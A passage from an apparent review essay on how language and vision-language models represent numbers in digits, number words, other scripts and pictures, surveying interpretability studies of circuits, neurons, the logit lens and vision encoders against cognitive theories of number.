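Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested whether the circuit for problems in words can also solve problems in digits, and vice versa, in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They used easier problems, such as 2 × 12 + 3, with three numbers, answers below 200, and a mix of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Qwen3 8B got 91% right in digits and 77% in words, counting only the first token of each answer.

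Their circuits are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. To test a circuit, they ran the model on a problem, leaving the circuit's connections alone but giving every other connection the value it had on a different problem. A score of 1 means the model fully kept its preference for the right answer, and 0 means it lost that preference. The table gives the scores for circuits containing the top 2.5% of connections.

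| Model | Digit sums, digit circuit | Digit sums, word circuit | Word sums, word circuit | Word sums, digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Except in Gemma, each circuit did nearly as well on the other format as that format's own circuit. But these scores need a baseline, because a circuit for an unrelated task can also preserve part of the answer. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for subject-verb agreement scored 0.24 on digit sums, and the circuit for spelling out an expression in words, without calculating it, scored 0.48. Such spelling-out circuits did worse on sums when the researchers cut each one to the smallest size that could still do its own task.

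These results may be compatible with the overlap of only a quarter that de Varda and colleagues found. Kisako and colleagues treat each MLP layer as a single component, whereas de Varda and colleagues count the units inside it, so sums in words and digits could pass through the same heads and layers while using partly different units within those layers. A few connections may also account for most of a circuit's effect, in which case two circuits could replace each other while sharing little overall.

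The same experiment shows that writing a sum in words doesn't make a model handle it like ordinary language. In Qwen3 8B, the circuits for digit sums and word sums both scored −0.01 on subject-verb agreement, so neither was useful for that grammar task. The same team's *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that arithmetic and ordinary language occupy separate regions of a model's representations. The circuit scores are better evidence that the model uses different components for each, because the same components can produce different representations for two kinds of text.

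### Symbols, word problems and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The numbers in the problems stayed in digits and the models always answered in digits, so the study is about the wording around the numbers rather than number words.

They looked for important MLP neurons at the last token in the later layers, using only problems the model had solved. They made a shortlist with attribution patching and ranked it with activation patching. The overlap between the three forms was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell as they added less important ones. The forms seem to share mainly the most important neurons, which may be another reason overlap was low in the much larger circuits of de Varda and colleagues.

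Removing the shared neurons badly impaired the models' arithmetic in all three forms, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers kept 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replaced the activity of the other late MLP neurons with averages, addition and subtraction almost fully recovered. All the attention heads and the MLP neurons in earlier layers remained intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

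Individual neurons often had similar roles in each form. A neuron might respond to results within a certain range or with a particular remainder. In Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons that the researchers could classify had exactly the same types of pattern in all three forms, compared with 5% when the labels were shuffled. For the other operations, the figure was 20 to 25%, compared with 1 to 2%.

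Naganna and colleagues then tried to repair mistakes. They chose pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in code or a word problem but not in symbols, and copied activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. The experiment had three conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers copied |
|---|---|
| Matched | The shared neurons' activations from a successful run with the same numbers |
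| Mismatched | The shared neurons' activations from a run with different numbers |
| Random | The activations of equally many randomly chosen neurons |

In Llama 3 8B, matched patching corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions with about 50 neurons per layer. It corrected 80 to 85% of the multiplications and about 90% of the divisions when the successful run was a word problem, but results for divisions varied when the successful run was code. Random patching corrected almost nothing. The researchers conclude that when a model fails in one form, it is usually because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

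The researchers discuss only the matched and random conditions, but the mismatched condition is important for interpreting the result. A linear probe can read the answer at the last token from layer 19 onwards, and the researchers copied neurons from layer 16 onwards, so matched patching may have given the model a finished answer. If it did, mismatched patching should make the model give the answer to the other problem. If the model instead solved its own problem, the patch would have restarted a calculation that still used the original numbers.

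The matched result shows that, for all three forms, the answer passes through neurons whose output the rest of the model can use in the same way, but it doesn't show that the model reached the answer by the same steps. The experiment would be worth repeating with 44 + 22 and "forty-four plus twenty-two" to test whether the digit circuit's activations can correct a sum that the model gets wrong in words.

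### Addition without a written sum

Some addition components are also active when the text contains no explicit addition problem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLP layers with a second network whose 30 million features are easier to interpret, traced how those features affected one another, and tested the result by changing the activity of features in the original model.

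"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the sum as near 92. In the other, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95. This resembles the human distinction between approximate quantity and memorised facts, but here both kinds of processing contribute to a single exact answer.

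Lindsey and colleagues then looked for other texts in which the "6 plus 9" feature was active. One was a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by a fixed amount per row. The feature was also active in academic references. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model gave the year as 1998 instead of 1995.

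This model evidently uses the same feature for addition in very different contexts. But all of these examples have numbers written in digits, so we can't tell from them whether "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" would also activate the feature. The researchers also selected these examples from their successes, and they say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

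Feucht and colleagues come closer to testing number words. Their work on months showed that Llama 3.1 8B can turn "six months after August" into 6 + 8. They found 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write to the part of the stream carrying the sum. Nearly all the neurons that met the same standard for months, weekdays or hours were among them. Removing these 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition in digits from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

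The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like the number features. One neuron with a period of 10 responded similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. Two others respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month just before or after the right one.

At least one small set of neurons adds numbers from both formats, since the question about months has "six" in words and the ordinary sum has 6 in digits. This result covers only one model and fairly small numbers, and the answer to the worded question is a month rather than a number word. It still fits the other studies well. Words and digits seem to share the components that do most of the adding, but the model needs additional components to read and write each format.

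### Are multiplication facts verbal?

Dehaene's theory also predicts that people recall 6 × 7 in words but work out 9 − 6 using magnitudes. A transformer organised the same way would solve 6 × 7 with its components for number words, even when the problem is written in digits, and would rely on those components much less for 9 − 6.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. De Varda and colleagues used only addition and subtraction. Kisako and colleagues included multiplication, but mixed it with the other operations in one set of problems. Naganna and colleagues studied multiplication separately, but not with number words. Lan and colleagues tested the effect of their number-word heads on addition and subtraction only.

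The available results give the prediction little support. In Llama 3 8B, the shared neurons for multiplication were no more distinctive than those for subtraction. For each operation, between a fifth and a quarter of them had exactly the same types of pattern in symbols, word problems and code. All 733 shared multiplication neurons responded to some numerical pattern, such as a range or a remainder. Recalling a rote phrase would not require such neurons, although the model could use them alongside memorised answers.

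Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the number helix affects multiplication as well as addition and subtraction. But the helix encodes both a number's size and its last digit, so this finding can't show whether models use the size or the last digit when they multiply.

Dehaene's prediction combines the claim that people recall products by rote with the claim that they recall them in words. The two go together in people because children recite their tables aloud, which makes the rote memory verbal, but they need not go together in a transformer. A language model can also learn "6 × 7 = 42" as a string of digits and symbols, which may appear more often in its training data than the same fact in words. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, looks like a memorised fact about digits.

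A proper test would use single-digit products and differences, because the theory contrasts recall with calculation for these problems. Researchers could locate the components a model uses for "six times seven" and "nine minus six", then remove each set while the model solves 6 × 7 and 9 − 6 in digits. They could also shift the model's representation of magnitude, which Dehaene's theory predicts should change the answer to 9 − 6 but not to 6 × 7. If a model had memorised its multiplication tables as strings of digits, its products would survive both the shift in magnitude and the removal of the components for number words. The theory predicts only the first of these results.

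## By what route does a number pass from one format to another?

A transformer could turn "42" into "forty-two" directly from symbol to symbol, as people seem able to do, or by way of the number's approximate magnitude. Dehaene's theory includes both routes. The transformer could also convert both formats into a shared representation that identifies the number exactly, much as McCloskey proposed for people.

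Each route should produce its own kind of mistake. A model that went through approximate magnitude would turn "forty-two" into a neighbour such as 41 or 43, and would miss by more on larger numbers. A direct link between symbols would more often lose or misplace a digit, giving 24 or 402. If the model used a shared exact representation, an error in that representation would show up whether the model answered in words or digits.

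### From "three hundred forty-two" to 342

A model that had learned only which numeral goes with each word would convert "three hundred forty-two" to 3100402, by writing 3, 100, 40 and 2 in order. In the correct numeral, 342, "hundred" is expressed by the position of the 3, third from the right, rather than by a digit of its own. The 2 replaces the 0 of 40.

A model could supply this missing step by value or by place:

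By value: 3 × 100 + 40 + 2 = 342

By place: _ _ _ → 3 _ _ → 3 4 _ → 3 4 2

The first method needs exact quantities, so an approximate magnitude code could not carry it out alone. The second method never uses the number's size. "Hundred" opens three places, and the other words fill them. This route is still direct, but it takes more than a word-by-word link, because no word in "three hundred two" fills the middle place and the model has to put a 0 there.

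The tokenizer affects how much of the conversion from words to digits a model must do at once. Given "three hundred forty-two", a model that writes one digit at a time can write the 3 and then attend to the words again to find the 4. Llama 3 writes 342 as a single token, so it has to combine all the words before it writes anything.

Translating a number between languages can also require regrouping its digits. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 21,600,900. English groups the digits in threes, as 21, 600 and 900, while Chinese groups them in fours, as 2160 and 0900, so the Chinese name means "two thousand one hundred sixty ten-thousands, zero, nine hundred". *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021), a study of translation systems, attributes many errors to unit words like the Chinese one for ten thousand, and argues that a system has to compute the amount. But a system could also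 write out the digits and regroup them without representing how large the number is.

### What mistakes do models make?

Xu and colleagues tested several models on 400 random integers, spread evenly over four ranges from below a thousand up to a trillion. The table shows the percentage of these integers that four of the models converted correctly without examples. ChatGPT here is the GPT-3.5 version.

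| Model | Digits to English | English to digits | Digits to Chinese | Chinese to digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 100 | 68.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.5 | 62.8 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 41.8 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 80.5 |
| ERNIE-Bot-turbo | 12.3 | 57.0 | 39.0 | 74.8 |

The last two models, both from Chinese companies, read Chinese number words better than English ones, while ChatGPT read the English ones better. Even if the models have a shared representation of number, they evidently need a separate skill to convert each language's words into it.

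All the models did worse on larger numbers, as would be expected if they used a magnitude route, but larger numbers also have longer names. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues made a second set of numbers with as many digits but shorter names, such as 7,000,001. ChatGPT converted these more accurately in every range. An approximate magnitude could hardly distinguish 7,000,001 from 7,000,000, so it would not help with such a number. The complexity of the name therefore seems to matter more than the size of the number, although models may also have seen nearly round numbers more often.

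Asking the models to think step by step lowered accuracy for every model, in both languages and both directions of conversion. ChatGPT's accuracy at converting English number words to digits fell from 100% to 68%. This might mean that the models had learned the conversion as a single step, and that writing out the parts gave them more chances to make mistakes.

Large units also caused errors in practical translation. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested open models on Chinese and English business data and found that Llama 3.1 8B had error rates as high as 20% for numbers with units such as "million" and "billion".

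Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, provides a clearer case of a rule that magnitude can't supply. Its number words take a suffix meaning "and" when they are part of a compound. The word for "thousand" has no suffix in 25,000, where it ends the number, but gains one in 25,001. The two numbers are only 0.00004 apart in natural logarithms, so a model has to get the suffix from the structure of the number. Gaim and Tesfamariam (2026), in *Tigrinya Number Verbalization*, gave six models 100 numbers, dates, prices and similar items to write out. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 65% right, and four of the others got between 17% and 44%. (The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, got 1%, mostly because it ran out of tokens.)

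Common errors in Tigrinya included missing suffixes, suffixes wrongly added to the teens, words borrowed from related languages, and digits left unconverted. These are mistakes in the grammar and vocabulary of the output. A model could make them even after identifying the number correctly, so they reveal little about the route it took before producing the words.

In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages with a common vocabulary but different rules, so that models couldn't rely on memorised number names. One language puts the ones before the tens, as German does, so 2022 is the equivalent of "two thousand two and twenty". The researchers showed each model a few dozen numbers with their names and asked for the names of 500 others below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly, but Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in four of the languages. In the other two, its only errors came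 from a mistake in the researchers' own grammar.

Li and Sproat conclude that Opus 4.8 has practically solved the problem, so a frontier model can learn an unfamiliar place-value system from a few examples. Their experiment doesn't identify an internal route, because the model could work out the rules in writing or write a program to apply them. Sproat had earlier seen models make unpredictable mistakes even in English. He and Li give the example of 1,234,567 read with the ending "five hundred seventy six". The last two digits are swapped, so the reading is off by only nine. This is hard to explain by an approximate magnitude, which would rarely be that close for a number over a million.

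A model could convert number words to digits directly, using only the grammar of the number's name. Older models had some of the information this route needs. In *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Johnson, Mak and colleagues (2020) examined the embeddings of number words in English, Japanese, Danish and French. The embeddings contained enough information to tell well-formed number names from ill-formed ones, but generally not enough to tell which of two numbers was larger.

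Researchers would learn more from wrong conversions if they sorted the errors by how close each was to the correct number in value and in digits, as Levy and Geva did for sums.

### Reading the middle layers

A transformer normally turns its activations into words only after the last layer. The logit lens is a method that does this after every layer. If h is the residual stream at some layer and o is the model's output vector for a token, then

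probability of the token ∝ exp(o · h)

The lens shows which token the model would write if it stopped at that layer, as in Lan and colleagues' study of sequences.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used the lens to argue that language models convert different kinds of input into one shared space in their middle layers. When Llama 3 8B processed Chinese text, for example, its activations between layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. The idea of a hub comes from a neuroscience theory in which the anterior temporal lobe combines information from sight, hearing and other sources.

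They then tested whether written sums also pass through this space. In the first experiment, they compared the model's vectors for sums in digits with those for sums in English words:

| Type of pair | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
| Same value, different numbers | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "nine plus six" | 1,247,836 |

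Exact translations were the most similar pairs. Their advantage was large in the early and middle layers, then faded almost to zero. Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that some similarity is expected because digits and the matching number words already have similar embeddings. Simply averaging the embeddings of "five", "plus" and "three" would give a vector close to the one for "5+3".

They put more weight on the pairs with the same value, which were more similar than pairs with different values even though the two sums contained different numbers. This could mean that the model represents the result, 8, in both formats. But sums with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size. All the sums that equal 8 are made of small numbers, while a random pair might be "5+3" and "seventy-one plus six". It would be better to compare "two plus six" with "two plus seven", because they contain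 nearly the same numbers but have different results.

In the second experiment, Llama 3 had to predict a missing number, such as the 3 that completes "8=5+". Until about layer 25 of 32, the lens gave the numeral "3" and the word "three" similar probabilities, and after that the numeral was more probable. With Chinese text, by contrast, the English word was clearly more probable in the later middle layers. For arithmetic, then, the shared space was no closer to English words than to digits.

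A tagged representation would explain this pattern. Suppose that the output vector for "3" is the sum of a number part u and a digit part d, and the vector for "three" is the sum of u and a word part w, with all three parts at right angles. If the residual stream contains only u, then

score for "3" = (u + d) · u = u · u

score for "three" = (u + w) · u = u · u

The lens gives both tokens the same probability. If later layers add d to the stream, the score for "3" rises and the score for "three" stays the same. On this account, the model determines which number to write before it determines the format. In the earliest layers, the probabilities may be equal simply because the lens can't decode either token.

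### Is the shared space made of words or of quantities?

Dehaene's theory also has a central representation, at least for estimation and comparison, but it encodes magnitude only approximately. The representation that Wu, Yu and colleagues describe is close to particular number words and numerals, and is apparently exact enough to distinguish 3 from 4, so it is more like McCloskey's abstract code than Dehaene's magnitude code.

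The logit lens can express activations only as tokens. If the model had a direction for magnitude, the lens would have no token for "roughly forty" and would show whichever number words or numerals were nearby. So the lens can show that a layer contains enough information to favour "three", but it can't rule out a magnitude code in the same layer.

Some research also challenges the idea of a language-neutral middle. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences, in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the vectors for each language, and in the first, middle and last layers, 98 to 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average. In a further experiment with over 200 languages, the language was also identifiable throughout the model.

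These results rule out a merged representation that loses the language, but not one that keeps it as a tag. If every Spanish sentence has the same Spanish tag, Spanish sentences will be closest to the Spanish average in every layer, even if their content is represented exactly as in Portuguese. Wu, Yu and colleagues instead tested whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the translation's language, so both findings can be true of the same layer. Martins and Dunn also averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, so their vectors include much information about individual words. Neither of their comparisons involved digits and number words, but a model that distinguishes Spanish from Portuguese in every layer could plausibly also distinguish "42" from "forty-two".

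### Changing the script

Many languages have their own characters for the digits 0 to 9. These correspond one to one with ordinary digits, so converting them needs no place-value step. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, used this correspondence to separate reading a number from calculating with it. They wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts and tested four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

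The models read the numerals well, converting 77 to 92% of the test numbers to ordinary digits on average. All four were perfect in several scripts, including Bengali and Devanagari. But when the problems were written in other scripts, accuracy fell by about 66 to 87% on average. Cipolotti and Butterworth's patient showed the opposite pattern and calculated well but transcoded poorly.

If a model automatically converted every numeral to a shared representation and calculated with that, it should have been able to add any numbers it could read. The result suggests that the models had a route from Bengali digits to ordinary ones but often didn't use it before calculating. Part of the loss may have come from difficulty writing the answers, because Reddy and colleagues had to adjust the randomness of the output to help the models produce rare numerals.

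The effects of different prompts support this interpretation. Telling a model the name of the script made no noticeable difference, while writing the word for the operation in a matching language helped considerably. The most effective prompt also listed which numeral corresponded to which ordinary digit. In a statistical analysis of three of the models, this prompt multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.8. Bengali numerals cut the odds to about a ninth of those for ordinary digits, so the prompt recovered only part of the loss. Models were also less accurate on scripts that the tokenizer split into more tokens per digit.

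Punctuation can have a similar effect. Reddy and colleagues rewrote numbers such as 922,436.38 in other conventions, including 922.436,38, the form common in continental Europe. Most of the models handled these inputs fairly well when they could answer in any format, but did worse when they had to answer in the same convention. They did worst with the European format, perhaps because groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in IP addresses rather than in sums. Two worked examples improved performance by 20 to 60%, while a description of the punctuation hardly helped. The models could evidently do the sums, and much of the difficulty was in writing the result.

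*ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) seems to show an even larger effect of examples. It tested 71 models on 210 Arabic number-reading tasks with Eastern Arabic numerals, such as ٤٢ for 42, and the Western ones used in English. Average accuracy was 29% without examples, 74% with three examples, and 80% when the examples included reasoning.

The models probably didn't have this much trouble reading the numerals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% with plain examples but 30% with examples that included reasoning, although the numbers were the same. If the scoring program found no marked answer in a response, it could take the last number in the text, so a model that read the numeral correctly and then mentioned another number could be marked wrong. The averages also combine the two kinds of numeral, so they can't show how much harder the Eastern ones were.

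Writing numbers as words instead of digits made little difference to the accuracy of embedding models. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 models could match questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" to the correct one of two answers, for example one with 20% and one with 5%. The models were right only 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Most did slightly better with words ("twenty-four") than with digits ("24"), possibly because the tokenizer splits long numerals into less familiar pieces. Since accuracy was close to chance in both formats, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the two formats lead to the same representation.

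### Changing the format of the answer

If a model computes a number before selecting the format to write it in, its mistakes should persist when the output format changes. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, came across a good test of this while studying how far models can count. They gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas. Each model counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items.

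Dai and Fan then asked for the count in English words, as four separate digits, or as the last digit alone. Seven model configurations followed these instructions. When the models answered in words, their counting limit was 0.80 to 1.28 times their limit with ordinary numerals, and the median ratio was exactly 1. Writing "one hundred and twelve" instead of 112 did not make counting consistently harder or easier.

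One of the models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, often gave an answer that was exactly 100 too low:

| Answer format | Errors past the limit | Exactly 100 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary numeral | 47 | 32 (68%) |
| English words | 62 | 31 (50%) |
| Separate digits | 58 | 42 (72%) |

Losing exactly one hundred while keeping the rest is an error in base-ten structure, not a slightly wrong estimate of magnitude. The model made this error whether it answered in words or digits, so it may have represented the count as hundreds, tens and ones before putting it into either format. But it also wrote out reasoning before answering, and Dai and Fan note that the hundred could have been lost there. If so, the model might simply have converted a wrong numeral from its reasoning into words.

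### Which interventions would separate the routes?

Most of the evidence so far is about what models write or what their activations resemble. To identify a route, researchers would have to change something along it while a model converts a number. These are the results each route would predict when the input is "forty-two" and the right output is 42:

| Intervention | Through magnitude | Direct link | Shared exact representation |
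|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the magnitude direction upwards | A larger number nearby, such as 45 | 42 | 42, or a larger number with the same last digit, such as 52 |
| Replace the last-digit feature for 2 with the one for 7 | About 42 | 42, if the link bypasses the feature | 47 |
| Once the model has read the whole number, stop later tokens from attending to "forty" | About 42 | The 4 is lost | 42 |

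The last test depends on where the model stores the number. With a direct link, the model would get the 4 in its output directly from the token "forty". With either of the other routes, it could already have combined the whole number at the token "two".

Wu, Yu and colleagues tried an intervention fairly close to these. In sums like "4=1+3", they changed Llama 3's activations at the plus sign in layer 25. They took the vector from an English prompt that leads to "two", subtracted the vector from one that leads to "three", such as "Eight equals to five plus", and added the difference to the digit sum's activations. This should make the model write 2 instead of 3. At the best strength, the model did so in over 90% of 846 sums and then added "+1", giving "4=1+2+1".

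A change derived from number words can therefore alter a numeral in a predictable way. The model still wrote digits, which is expected if the vectors have format tags, because the subtraction cancels the tag for words. Wu, Yu and colleagues also take the added "+1" as a sign that the intervention affected the model's reasoning. But the model might have added "+1" even if someone had typed the 2, because the incomplete equation "4=1+2" was already in its context. The intervention also can't distinguish a shared exact representation from a shared representation of magnitude, because "two" and "three" differ in both identity and size.

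Dai and Fan's experiments on six open models provide some evidence against a magnitude route, at least near the output. They found a direction along which the activations at the prompt's last token increased with the count, but moving the activations along it almost never changed the answer. When they copied the whole final-layer state from another prompt, the model began its answer as it would have for that prompt, even if they reset the position along the count direction. The number the model was about to write must have been stored elsewhere in the activations. In three of the models, though, moving the activations along the count direction earlier in the prompt, at the items being counted, did change the answer. The task was also counting rather than converting one symbol into another.

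The best template for a direct test is a study of how models copy text. Psychologists think people read words by two routes, one through letters and sounds and the other through whole words and their meanings. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found something similar in Llama 2 7B. One group of attention heads copies text token by token, and another copies whole words by meaning. Without the first group, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate, and it tended to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated. Removing the second group made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense.

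Feucht and colleagues then took the output of the meaning heads from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian and copied it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Spanish prompt's word, but in Chinese. When they instead copied the output of a third group of heads, which carry information about the task, the model kept the Japanese prompt's word but changed the language it wrote it in.

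The same experiment would work with numbers. One prompt could convert "forty-two" to digits while another converted 17 to words. If the meaning heads carry numbers in a shared form, copying their output from the first prompt to the second should make the model write "forty-two". Copying the output of the task heads instead should make it write 17 in digits. Removing the token-copying heads would show whether the conversion also depends on them. Researchers don't appear to have tried this experiment, or any of the tests in the table, on a model converting number words to digits. In the closest result, Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit for spelling out an expression preserves part of a model's performance on sums. This shows that transcoding and arithmetic share components, but not whether those components represent magnitude.

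## Are pictured quantities and pictured digits represented alike?

In the triple-code model, three dots and the numeral 3 evoke the same magnitude. Text-only models can't process pictures of dots, so research on how they represent magnitude can test only part of that claim. With a network that accepts images, researchers can input three dots, three raised fingers and a handwritten 3, and check whether it represents them alike.

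### The step from 2 to 3

Sonthalia and colleagues ran this check on 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector. Some were trained on labelled pictures, some on pictures alone, and 15 on pictures paired with text. For each number, the researchers used 100 pictures each of dots, raised fingers, computer-rendered spheres and handwritten digits.

The test was whether going from 2 to 3 always moves a picture's vector in the same direction. Real pictures rarely differ only in number, so each picture of 2 was matched with a picture of 3 of the same kind, with the matches chosen to minimize the total distance between the vectors. The difference between two matched vectors is one step.

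Their measure, direction consistency, is an average of cosines. Within one kind of picture, they compared each step with the average of the other 99. If the average included the step being tested, it would lean towards that step even if all the steps were random. Across kinds, they compared each step in one kind with the average step in another:

consistency within digits = mean of cos(one digit step, average of the other digit steps)

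consistency from dots to digits = mean of cos(one digit step, average dot step)

Each encoder had 16 scores, so a score counted as significant only if it beat the score for random pairs of pictures with a p-value below 0.05/16, or about 0.003.

Every encoder had a consistent direction for number within each kind of picture, but that direction carried over from one kind to another in only 46.9% of the 552 tests. The step from young to old carried over between faces and hands in 94.6% of tests, and the step from dog to horse carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age and species have visual cues that stay the same across kinds of picture, such as wrinkles or the shape of the animal. A handwritten 3 and three dots share no obvious visual cue.

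The table shows the scores for one encoder of each type. A dash means that the score was not significantly above the baseline.

| Encoder | Learned from | Within dots | Within digits | Dots to digits | Digits to dots | Dots to spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled pictures | 0.50 | 0.45 | – | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 0.47 | 0.61 | – | – | 0.12 |
| MAE | Pictures alone | 0.67 | 0.52 | – | – | 0.30 |
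| CLIP | Pictures and text | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The score of 0.17 understates the similarity between the average steps because single steps are noisy. Even CLIP's digit steps score only 0.66 against their own average. Dividing 0.17 by 0.66 gives a rough estimate of 0.26 for the cosine between the average dot step and the average digit step. The same calculation from digits to dots gives 0.25, and SigLIP's scores give 0.26 in both directions. The dot and digit directions in these two encoders are therefore about 75 degrees apart, which is closer to separate codes (90 degrees) than to a merged or tagged one (0 degrees). SigLIP's directions for dots and spheres are only about 45 degrees apart.

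### Does language supply the link?

Of the five encoders in the table, only the two that learned from text transfer the step from dots to digits. Text could plausibly supply the link, because CLIP's training pulls the vector for each picture towards the vector for its caption, and the captions "three dogs" and "a shirt with the number three" share a number word. A supervised encoder also learns from words, but its labels usually name the object in the picture, not how many there are.

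In DINOv3, the direction from 2 to 3 carried over weakly among dots, fingers and spheres, with scores of 0.08 to 0.12, but not between digits and anything else. So training on pictures alone was enough to produce a weak common direction among sets of objects, but not to link it to the symbol. This resembles Dehaene's account of how children learn numerals.

The encoders trained with text may also be better at representing number in general. Across all 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within each kind also had more consistent directions across kinds (a rank correlation of 0.68). But MAE's directions for dots were about as consistent as SigLIP's, and they didn't carry over to digits.

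The encoders also differ in their training pictures, and those trained on captioned pictures may have seen many more printed numerals. Sonthalia and colleagues make no causal claim. A better test would be to train two copies of one network on the same pictures, one with full captions and the other with the numbers removed from the captions.

A common direction for one step also falls far short of showing a number line. If dots and digits shared a magnitude code, the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 should carry over between them too, and the numbers should stay in order. The study of numbers covered only 2 and 3, so the similarity could be partly an accident of how people write those two digits.

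Learning symbols may also change how a network represents quantity. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network modelled on the brain's visual pathway, which researchers trained to map between sets of objects and number symbols. Training completely reorganised its representations of quantity. The units that had responded to number before training were not critical to the new representations, so the symbols were not simply attached to an existing code.

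### The same sum in text and in a picture

Researchers can compare pictured digits with typed ones more directly, because a vision-language model can solve the same arithmetic problem in either form. Such a model has a vision encoder that turns parts of the image into vectors, which a language model processes along with the text. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions, either as text or as images of black print on a white background. As described earlier, a subspace from one medium recovered only 53.2% of the effect in the other, but nearly all of it after rotation and rescaling.

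They considered three hypotheses about how the model represents the answer in the two media:

- It uses the same directions for both.
- It arranges the numbers in the same way, but along different directions.
- The representations are alike only because the model is about to write the same digit.

The 53.2% counts against identical directions, especially since reusing a subspace between addition and subtraction within one medium recovered 77.3%. Averaged over matching and different operations, subspaces from pictures recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, but subspaces from text recovered only 33.4% of the effect in pictures. Changes from one number to another were also smaller in the picture condition, and the best fit scaled the changes from text by about 0.65.

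To test the hypothesis about the next digit, Juan and colleagues divided each 22-dimensional subspace into two parts. The first part has nine dimensions and contains everything in the subspace that directly affects which digit the model writes next. Nine are enough because ten digits differ from their average in at most nine independent directions. The other 13 dimensions have no direct effect on that choice. They aligned these 13 dimensions between conditions using 80 of the numbers from 0 to 99, then tried to match the other 20. They matched 75.5% correctly, compared with 38.3% for random subspaces that also had no direct effect on the digit, and 5% for guessing.

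The model also uses these 13 dimensions. The researchers replaced their contents with those for another number with the same first digit, such as 57 when the answer was 52. The model still wrote the 5 first, but in 77.6% of such cases its preferred second digit changed to that of the other number. It had therefore represented the whole answer before writing any of it, so the resemblance between text and pictures does not just reflect preparation for the next digit.

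The results best fit the second hypothesis, that the arrangement is the same but lies along partly different directions. In the terms used for words and digits, this is between tagged and separate. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, gave similar results, with 93% of unseen numbers matched correctly. Random subspaces in that model reached 72%, so the common arrangement is not confined to the dimensions the researchers selected.

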